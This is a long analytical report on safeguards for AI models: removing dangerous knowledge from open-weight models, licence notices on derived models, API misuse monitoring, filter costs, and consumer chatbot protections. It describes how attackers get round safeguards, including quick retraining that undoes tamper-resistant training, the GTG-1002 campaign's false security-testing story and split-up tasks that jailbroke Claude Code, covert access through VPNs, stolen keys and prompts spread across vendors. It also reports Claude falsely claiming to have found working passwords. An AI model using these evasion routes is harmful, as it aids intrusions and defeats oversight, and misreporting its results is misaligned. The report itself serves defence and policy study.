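A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model it has already trained. In unlearning, the developer adjusts the weights until the model can no longer answer questions on a dangerous subject, while checking that it still answers others. In tamper-resistant training, the developer also repeatedly retrains the model for harm, as an attacker might, and adjusts the weights so that such retraining achieves less. Both methods are attractive because they don't require training a new model from scratch.

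*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported the first method to withstand the range of attacks its developers tried. According to O'Brien and colleagues, other researchers later tested the method and found that it resisted retraining poorly and left models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

Defences meant to survive the release of weights have repeatedly failed when other researchers tested them. Casper and colleagues (2026) note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but in other researchers' tests the best defences last for only several hundred steps of retraining. Those that last longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge. Attacks may also need no retraining. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple, well-known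 methods raised attackers' success against recent defences from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

The usual explanation is that these methods hide knowledge without removing it. A model stores what it learns in its main training throughout its weights, and brief extra training mostly changes its output. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning has often obscured dangerous knowledge in this way. They also cite evidence that the difference between a model with safeguards and one with them removed grows as models get larger, which would mean that these safeguards protect least in the largest models, where they matter most.

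Developers are using some of these techniques anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) identifies how well the techniques work against real misuse as a key gap in the evidence.

Some researchers are trying to avoid the problem by changing what a developer releases. One approach trains a model so that a dangerous ability sits in a separate module, which the developer leaves out of the download. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have shown this only at small scale. Another approach encrypts the model so that it runs only with the developer's authorisation, but according to Casper and colleagues, the existing tools for computing on encrypted models handle only tens of millions of parameters. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were not considered large, yet they were at least a hundred times larger than that.

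### The UK institute's ratings

In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's safeguards team published its "best guess" of how well each tool works for open-weight models, and said that future research could change its mind. The institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so its high rating of filtering is not an independent check on that experiment. The team's main judgements are as follows.

| Tool | The institute's judgement |
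|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Among the two most important tools; major problems remain |
| Full-access audits | Among the two most important; they measure the danger so that the developer can decide whether to publish |
| Tamper-resistant training | Attackers can easily undo current methods, in minutes |
| Filters published with the model | Users can trivially disable them, but they help prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated wrongdoers |
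| Tracing a model's origin | People can evade it with some effort; still useful, like fingerprints in a criminal case |
| Marks on AI-generated content | People can remove them, but they help researchers study how such content spreads |
| Staged release | Lets the developer watch how people use the model before widening access |
| Customer vetting | Helps the developer monitor use and choose who gets access |
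| Withdrawing a model | Cannot recall copies, but can slow their spread; a safer replacement may make the old model obsolete |
| Keeping the weights private | A strong defence against many of the risks that follow release |

Most of the strong entries concern what a developer does before publishing the weights. After that, the institute's tools can slow misuse or help people study it, but none reliably prevents it.

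### What platforms and hosts can do

Tse and colleagues expect the sites that distribute models and the companies that run them to take over customer vetting and misuse monitoring once a model's weights are published. These businesses have some control. Hugging Face, for example, can require people to request access before they download a model.

The number of models makes it hard for hosting platforms to enforce their rules. Hugging Face held more than two million public model repositories by October 2025, and Casper and colleagues note that such platforms struggle to find and remove models that violate their policies. A model's description may not show what it can do, so the platform would have to test it. Testing how dangerous each model could become after further training would take far more computing power, and people keep uploading new models.

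Hosting companies are better placed to enforce safeguards because they can see what a model is doing, and they matter more as models outgrow the hardware most people own. A careful host can replace much of the developer's control over how ordinary users use a very large model.

Each company that hosts an open-weight model sets its own rules, and customers can leave a strict host for a more lenient one. Requiring all hosts to monitor use would make switching less useful, at least within one country, but it could do little about a well-funded criminal group that buys its own machines.

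The law is also unclear about who must act. Under European guidance, a company that significantly changes a general-purpose model's abilities or risks becomes responsible for it as a provider. Tse and colleagues say it remains unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to cause harm. A Chinese standards committee has asked developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and to tell users what a model may not be used for.

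### Tracing copies

A developer can mark a model's weights so that experts can recognise a copy later. Even without a mark, researchers can sometimes infer from the weights which model a copy came from. If police found an altered model on a suspect's computer, these methods might show that it came from Llama or Qwen. The developer would learn something about misuse that it could no longer observe directly. But the methods would not show who altered the model, and they would come too late to stop the first crime. The UK institute thinks the main barrier is getting platforms to adopt these methods.

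### Whether use restrictions survive

Many developers also rely on licences that forbid certain uses. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these restrictions remain visible when people publish modified versions of the models. The study analysed 2.14 million repositories on Hugging Face and followed 1,916 restricted models through about 134,000 descendants.

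A model's licence might forbid surveillance. Someone could retrain the model to write better Polish and upload the new version without filling in the licence field, and someone else could then merge that version with another model. Each new version inherits abilities through the weights, but it keeps the restriction only if the person who made it writes the restriction down again.

Safeguards usually do not survive the release of weights. Xu and colleagues found that among models descended from a released model, the share with a visible restriction halves about every 1.31 steps of descent. At that rate, about a fifth still show one after three steps. They also found that for 38% of models after one step, and 9% after seven, an outsider could tell from public records whether restrictions applied.

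These figures measure missing notices, not misuse, since a person may obey a restriction by chance without seeing it, or see it and ignore it. Counting models also overstates the importance of those furthest from the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away, so the loss of notices in the first round is more troubling.

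Many popular models are released under permissive licences, which do not restrict how the models are used. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 leading models it examined had such licences. About 18% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, had a separate policy.

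Xu and colleagues compared models with PyPI, a public library of Python software where programs list the packages they depend on in machine-readable form. Restrictive licences weakened there too, but not steadily with each step. Open sharing therefore does not make the loss inevitable, and a platform could reduce it.

One remedy is to make each model automatically inherit the licence of the model it was built from. In simulations, this helped only when the platform enforced it almost perfectly, because some families of models begin with an original that has no stated licence terms. Requiring every uploader to declare the terms worked better, even with moderate enforcement.

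A declaration would help honest companies. For example, a bank could find out whether it may use a model to screen job applicants, and its lawyers could hold the supplier to the answer. But a declaration would not restrain someone who wants to break the rules. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences restricting AI uses were kept in only 4.2% of cases where a model was built into an application. It recommends that owners who need compliance add contracts or limit who can download the model.

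## What monitoring a hosted model achieves and costs

Unlike a licence, an API lets the seller watch what customers do and cut them off, so the case for keeping weights private depends heavily on how well this monitoring and enforcement works. Nearly all the evidence on that comes from the sellers themselves, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish reports on the misuse they find.

### From account to ban

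Monitoring begins with the API key, a secret string that the seller gives each customer and that the customer's software sends with every request. The key links each request to the paying customer's account. The seller also sees the network address each request comes from, so it can refuse traffic from countries it doesn't serve, though people there often use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be elsewhere.

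The seller logs prompts and answers and keeps them for a limited time, unless the contract provides for zero data retention. A filter checks each exchange while the model is still writing and can stop the answer.

A filter usually judges one conversation at a time, so analysts and software also search the logs for patterns across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives several examples. About 70 news sites looked independent but used the same hosting, which helped investigators trace them to one Claude account and a French advertising agency. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 accounts to mass-produce fake political news.

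Someone then has to decide what the suspicious activity means. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can lead to vaccines as well as weapons, but the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it.

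Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that had disguised the traffic, told governments and other AI companies, and published the case. In the last step, repair, staff use what they learned to improve the filters and recognise similar behaviour. The platform's operator still regained access within days and was soon using new identities, so Anthropic had to start looking again.

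### What an API seller cannot see

A company that sells API access knows its customers but often doesn't know who their users are. One account in Anthropic's report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of these customers used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

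To narrow this gap, OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers attach to each request a code that stands for the end user. A customer can make the code by scrambling a username with a one-way formula, so that the same person always gets the same code but the seller doesn't learn the name. Suppose a tutoring app has 100,000 pupils and one of them asks 20 times how to build a bomb. The seller can tell from the codes that all 20 requests came from the same pupil, and can ask the customer to remove that pupil. Otherwise it would see only 20 bad requests among millions from a single key, and could block only the whole app.

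The customer creates these codes, so the system depends on the customer's honesty. A reseller that wants to hide its users can leave the codes out or invent a new one for every request.

Stolen API keys cause a similar problem, because the thief's activity looks to the seller like a legitimate customer's. Anthropic describes criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with the owners' own. The hacktivist had 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14.

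The seller also can't see why someone wants an answer. A security consultant and an attacker may both ask whether a server has a known flaw. Some harmful projects consist almost entirely of ordinary requests, as Anthropic found when a Russian procurement manager used Claude to look up suppliers and write requests for price quotes. Only the manager's briefings to a superior showed that the aim was to get around European trade controls.

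Finally, a user can divide a task among several companies' models, so that no company sees all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. The chikungunya platform sent a competitor's model prompts that Claude would refuse. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing information. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya that was posting from fake accounts.

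### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a seller stopping a serious attack. The hackers, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

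The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They had built software that broke each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In a typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes checking the results and approving the break-in.

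Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The false story had got past Claude's refusal training, but the attack went on long enough to trigger detection. At its busiest, the group's software sent several requests a second. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected.

By then the hackers had broken into a handful of their targets. At one technology company, they had Claude search databases for proprietary information. Evidence also suggested that they had passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying. Banning the Claude accounts could not remove those teams from the victims' networks, so the warnings may have mattered more.

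Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, but some of Claude's work continued across several days, so the hackers had at least that long and possibly much longer. Claude's mistakes also slowed them down and helped limit the harm. It claimed to have found passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI company could have detected or banned it. This supports the case for hosted access, but only as a way to cut an attack short. Anthropic is the only source for most of the story. It named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that outsiders could have used to check its account. Its 2026 report does include such traces for many cases.

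### What the later reports add

Anthropic's 2026 cases range from operations it caught before they had much effect to ones that had already done serious damage. The French advertising agency had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little attention from real readers. A Russian espionage operation had targeted more than 20 organisations and taken more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government authority before Anthropic stopped it.

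A ban can come too late even when an attack has not yet succeeded. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Filters blocked many of its requests but not all. Before Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

In another case, filters seem to have limited the damage without blocking the user entirely. A researcher planning dangerous experiments on bird flu could use only Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the help the researcher got was mostly clerical. The company also found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. That may mean the safeguards work, but Anthropic would report the same thing if it had missed the misuse.

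OpenAI's recent reports mostly concern propaganda. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an elaborate operation built around a supposed research institute in Israel. The operation seems to have reached few people. In October the company reported a more successful one, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Russian operators had run a think tank in Latin America as a front, and its local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-category scale that investigators commonly use for such campaigns, in which a higher number means a wider reach. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

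The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to create propaganda. The bans therefore took away an office tool more than a means of reaching the public. However, the reports let OpenAI see the whole organisation, which a social media company might never have done because it sees only the finished posts.

### Why bans do not reveal the detection rate

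Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Neither figure shows how much misuse the companies missed.

The detection rate is the number of abusive accounts a company catches divided by the number that exist. Anthropic knows how many it caught but not how many existed. If 1,000 accounts were using Claude for hacking that year, it caught 83% of them, but if there were 100,000, it caught less than 1%. A rise in bans is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect more misuse, better detection or stricter rules. One offender with 29 accounts can add 29 bans to the total.

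Published cases are a still smaller and less typical sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. Some of its cases began with outside information. For example, it first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who study the Wagner mercenary group. Its own systems had not yet found that operation, though they might have later.

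A seller could estimate its detection rate by paying testers to misuse the service in realistic ways, without telling its investigators, and counting how many testers the investigators catch. This would measure detection only for the kinds of misuse the testers thought of. Companies publish similar tests of their filters, which are easier to measure because the tester knows at once whether the filter blocked the answer.

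### What filters cost

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the benefits and costs of a filter. Its constitutional classifiers, introduced in 2025, are small models trained on artificial examples to allow or block the kinds of content set out in a written "constitution". Anthropic used them mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%.

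According to Anthropic, the first version added 23.7% to the cost of computing and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 more refusals per million harmless queries.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a much cheaper successor. All of them work at Anthropic. Their system has two stages:

1. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed, scores every answer as the model writes it. This costs almost nothing.
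2. If the score is high, a separate classifier reads the prompt and answer together. The system combines the two scores and stops the answer if the result is above a threshold.

For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those queries were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals should be lower.

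Most of this fall from 0.38% seems to have come from changes other than the new design, because a version of the older design refused just 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues tested it. The saving in computing is clearer, since the new system uses 3.5% as much as that older version. If the older version added about 23.7% to the computing needed, as the one in 2025 did, the new system would add a little under 1%.

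Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight test questions. Attackers still get past even well-tested filters.

Anthropic's low figures are for a weapons filter, which covers a narrow subject. Few customers have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with nerve agents, but security staff send real attack code to models every day, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. An equally strict hacking filter would probably refuse many more legitimate requests, so Anthropic's figures are a poor guide to its drawbacks.

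The probe also works only for a company that can read the model's internal activity. Developers can do this on their own servers, and so can any company that hosts an open-weight model. A business that uses a closed model through an API cannot, so it would need a separate, more expensive filter if it wanted to do its own monitoring.

### What closer monitoring costs

OpenAI has published a much higher figure for a different task. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it expanded its monitoring of its models during training and testing, and of all tool use by its Astra model. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

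The system looks for misbehaviour by the model, such as breaking into a computer without permission, rather than misuse by customers. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every word fragment. They pass anything worrying to other AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and everything it has done with its tools. If a serious alert reaches staff and they can't rule out a problem within 30 minutes, they should pause the work.

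OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass the cost of the monitoring on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI didn't say how much of its computing it monitors this way, so outsiders can't work out the total cost.

The 20% is therefore not an estimate of the cost of monitoring API customers. But customers also run agents that work for hours, and GTG-1002's attack looked harmless until someone considered many steps together. To catch such attacks early, a seller might have to examine long sessions almost as closely as OpenAI examines its own agents, which could cost far more than a filter for weapons questions.

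### Why monitoring costs small sellers more

Computing costs rise with the number of requests, but much of the staffing cost doesn't. Even a small seller needs people who can investigate suspicious accounts, deal with the police and update the filters. Companies don't publish what they spend on monitoring, so the following figures are invented.

Suppose each request costs $0.002 in computing, a filter adds 1% to that, and one request in 100,000 needs a human review that costs $5. Suppose also that every seller needs a core team of eight people, who cost $250,000 each a year.

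| Yearly cost | Large seller, 50 billion requests | Small seller, 500 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the model | $100 million | $1 million |
| Filter | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Human review | $2.5 million | $25,000 |
| Core team | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total for monitoring | $5.5 million | $2.035 million |
| Monitoring compared with computing | 5.5% | 204% |

Monitoring costs *F*/*N* + *v* per request, where *F* is the yearly cost of the core team, *N* is the yearly number of requests and *v* is the cost of filtering and review per request. For both sellers, *v* is $0.00007, or 7 cents per thousand requests. The large seller pays a total of 11 cents per thousand requests, while the small one pays $4.07, of which $4 is for the core team.

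Cheaper filters therefore help large sellers most. If both companies had been using a filter that added 23.7% to computing costs, switching to one that adds 1% would cut the large seller's monitoring bill by about four-fifths and the small seller's by a tenth.

A small seller would probably not hire eight people. It might employ one or two and miss more abuse, or sell through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, where AWS can do some of the monitoring. Several small companies could also share a team of investigators, though they would have to let that team see their customers' prompts. A small company that hosts an open-weight model has the same costs and competes with hosts that may do no monitoring.

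## Safeguards in consumer chatbots at large scale

A core safety team that a small API seller could hardly afford costs the developer of a mass-market chatbot almost nothing per user. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. It doesn't publish what it spends on automated safeguards, but $100 million a year would be about 8 cents per user. A developer with a million users would have to spend $100 per user to match that.

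Human attention doesn't get cheaper in the same way. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so OpenAI earns money from them only by showing ads or persuading them to subscribe. Suppose a free user brings in $5 a year, and a reviewer who costs $40,000 a year reads 210 cases a week, at ten minutes each. One review then costs about $3.70, nearly three-quarters of what the user brings in in a year. These figures are also assumptions. A business customer that spends thousands of dollars a month would justify far more of a reviewer's time.

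OpenAI also knows very little about most of these people. Some use ChatGPT without signing in, and someone whose account OpenAI has closed can try to open another. The company has to work out from what people type, and when, whether a user is a child, a novelist or a danger to someone.

### Rare events among a billion users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If those shares still held among 1.2 billion users, they would amount to 1.8 million and 840,000 people a week, with some people in both groups. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially, because these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement have a large effect.

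Any detector that finds these people will also flag others by mistake. Let *p* be the share of users who are at risk, *r* the share of those users whom the detector catches, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. The share of flagged users who are really at risk is then

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, even a small *f* produces more false alarms than correct ones. The table below assumes that one user in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning a violent attack, a figure chosen only for illustration. It also assumes that the detector catches 90% of them.

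| Share of other users wrongly flagged | Flagged for suicide risk each week | Correctly flagged | Flagged for planned violence each week | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.6 million | 12% | 12.0 million | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 2.8 million | 57% | 1.2 million | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1.7 million | 93% | 121,000 | 0.9% |

With a false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI would need about 65,000 reviewers to read the suicide flags alone. Even a detector that never raised a false alarm would produce 1.6 million flags a week, enough work for about 7,700 people. For planned violence, nearly all the work would come from false alarms. Even in the bottom row, reviewers would read about 111 harmless people's conversations for every dangerous person they found.

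A real system can do better than this by checking conversations in several stages and keeping a record of earlier false alarms, such as a user who was flagged while writing a crime novel. It can also flag fewer people, but then it misses more of those at risk. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

How much error a company can tolerate depends on what it does after its software flags a conversation. If ChatGPT shows a helpline number to someone who is only writing a sad song, the mistake does little harm, so a program can make that decision millions of times a week. Sending the police to the songwriter's home would be a much more serious mistake, so a person should review the case first.

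### Crisis responses

OpenAI has therefore automated most of its response to people in distress. ChatGPT directs them to crisis helplines and suggests breaks during long sessions. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating the models' answers or advising on the approach. Their time is expensive, but OpenAI can apply what it learns from them to every conversation.

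OpenAI estimated that these changes made responses that fell short of its guidelines 65% less frequent in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In difficult test conversations on the same subjects, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers than with the older GPT-4o.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure whether ChatGPT gave the kind of answer OpenAI wanted, not whether fewer people hurt themselves. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI didn't say how often ChatGPT fell short in real conversations before the update. If the rate had been 5%, a 65% cut would leave 1.75%. If 1.8 million people a week each received one crucial answer, about 31,500 of them would still get a poor one.

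### Estimating who is a child

Consumer chatbots have long asked users for their age, but children can lie. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages instead. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model considers how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they have given. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds general conversation topics to the list. If the estimate is uncertain, the system treats the user as a minor.

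Since August 2026, those users have received ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). It also limits violent role play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can send a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, which reports whether the user is an adult and deletes the images within seven days.

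The system misclassifies both minors and adults. The Decoder, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the system classified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the error rate was about 12% "at one point", so it may have fallen since.

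TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite mistake, in which adults were put in teen mode and had to give up more personal information to get out. OpenAI hasn't said how common this is. If the system misjudged 1% of 1.1 billion adults, it would restrict 11 million people. OpenAI could catch more teenagers by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but that would annoy more adults.

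Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, tested the system on accounts registered to adults. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, its testers sent 982 prompts over a week, in which they mentioned middle school and puberty and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the ages in its replies but never switched the accounts to teen mode. A week may have given the system too little history to judge the accounts' usual patterns, but children who state their age should be the easiest to identify.

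Parents can link their account to a teenager's and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. They can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its software and human reviewers see signs of acute distress. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes the same group's tests of these alerts. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent, spent 15 minutes talking about cutting herself. Others continued for up to an hour. No parent received an alert, though some of the other protections worked. The tests don't show whether the software missed the conversations or the reviewers hadn't got to them. The difference matters because OpenAI could fix a delay in human review only by hiring more people or reviewing less.

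Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, chose a blunter safeguard, barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with the characters. It announced the ban a year after a Florida mother sued the company in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters. The ban means the company doesn't have to judge which of a teenager's conversations are dangerous, though it still has to determine which users are under 18. It also takes the product away from teenagers who were using it harmlessly.

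### When OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation can reach the police. Software flags it, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. If the reviewer sees signs of serious harm, other staff investigate and assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. For someone who may hurt only themselves, it relies on helplines, parents and, under a plan it announced in April, a contact an adult user has named in advance.

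The threshold became notorious after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teaching assistant at the local school, and then herself.

OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user before she killed eight people in Canada at age 18. Over several days in June 2025, she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, and the company's software flagged her account. 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), which also draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought she might commit real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian authorities, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning, according to the Independent's *ChatGPT-maker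 OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

OpenAI has a reason to set the threshold high. Very few of the many people who write about shootings will shoot anyone, so if the company reported everyone who wrote as she did, most of its reports might concern harmless people. A visit from armed police can frighten a family badly, and 444 says OpenAI weighs that harm against the risk of violence. But if staff wait for a user to state a target, a weapon and a date, they will miss anyone who plans an attack without telling the chatbot those details.

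The ban did little to protect the public. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, admitted that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI discovered that account only after her name became public. Closing an account stops a user from getting help through it, but if nobody tells the authorities, the company may also lose its best view of what that person is planning.

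It is unclear whether a warning would have prevented the attack. 444 reports that police had visited her home several times over her mental health and had once temporarily removed guns. Other warning signs were scattered. Cheng and Jones reported for Reuters that she had made a Roblox game in which players shot people in a mall. A report from OpenAI eight months before the attack could have given the police a reason to look again. When BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* covered the case, OpenAI hadn't made her conversations public, so outsiders couldn't judge how strong that reason would have been.

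OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting accounts. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these rules the company would have reported the account.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests. One referral concerned a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he might kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. They held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and orders to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over what he had typed but not ChatGPT's replies.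 The referral may have saved the boy's life, but it is also possible that the man would never have hurt anyone.

Two hundred referrals a quarter is about 15 a week. In the invented example above, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, reviewers would report 120 innocent people a week even if they wrongly referred only one in 1,000 of the harmless people flagged. OpenAI must therefore be flagging far fewer people, clearing nearly everyone it flags, or facing fewer dangerous users than I assumed.

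The company reports child sexual abuse material far more often. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report it once they know of it, and software can match a known illegal image without inferring what the user intends to do. The clearing house reviews the reports before passing them to the police, so OpenAI doesn't have to do all the sorting itself. OpenAI explains in its notes on an earlier count that several reports can concern the same person, so the figure doesn't give the number of offenders.

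AI developers have no legal duty to report every dangerous conversation. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says that OpenAI suspended users who had asked about making poisons and biological weapons but didn't report any of them to the authorities, and that the law didn't require it to.

### The price of caution

Safeguards can make a consumer chatbot less attractive. Break reminders and quiet hours reduce the time people spend with it, and a chatbot that discourages emotional attachment may lose users to one that encourages it. The commercial interest in keeping users engaged conflicted with safety in OpenAI's plan for an "Adult Mode" that would allow erotic conversations. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely but said the feature was still coming.

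Age prediction also affects OpenAI's income directly, because the company shows no advertisements to accounts it treats as belonging to minors. It loses some advertising revenue when it mistakes an adult for a teenager, and may gain some when it mistakes a teenager for an adult. I know of no evidence that this has influenced the threshold it sets for treating an account as a minor's, but outsiders can't check because it doesn't publish how often it makes either mistake.

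Safeguards that reduce privacy can hurt users as much as the company. Software that estimates ages has to analyze everyone's habits, including those of adults. To find people planning attacks, staff have to read some conversations that innocent users thought were private. Someone who fears that staff will read their conversations may stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, so it can't suggest where to get help.

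A developer may deliberately accept some wrongful blocking. In October 2026 OpenAI said it would refuse teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse for violence, even when the question "appears harmless", according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. ChatGPT would also give all users fewer details of past mass attacks. A rule about subjects is easy to apply because nobody has to judge the user's intentions, but it also blocks a teenager researching gun laws for a school essay. For biology, executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often because they might block health researchers, according to the *Wall Street Journal* account in The Decoder.

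### The price of neglect

Lawsuits have made it more expensive for OpenAI to neglect safety. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, counts seven lawsuits that people brought against the company in 2025 over psychological harm. In September 2026 the province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Eight American states sued in October. *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reports that the states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, and that the province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school. The lawsuits don't prove that OpenAI broke the law, but even a case it wins costs money and may expose its internal discussions.

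Legislators have also begun to write specific duties into law. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and lets injured people sue. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The knowledge requirement weakens this rule, because a company may avoid the duty by not learning its users' ages. New York also requires crisis procedures.

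These pressures seem to have at least partly worked on OpenAI. It changed its criteria for referring users to police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but it promised direct contacts with Canadian police only after ministers had summoned its executives. BetaKit reported that Canada's justice minister had threatened legislation by then.

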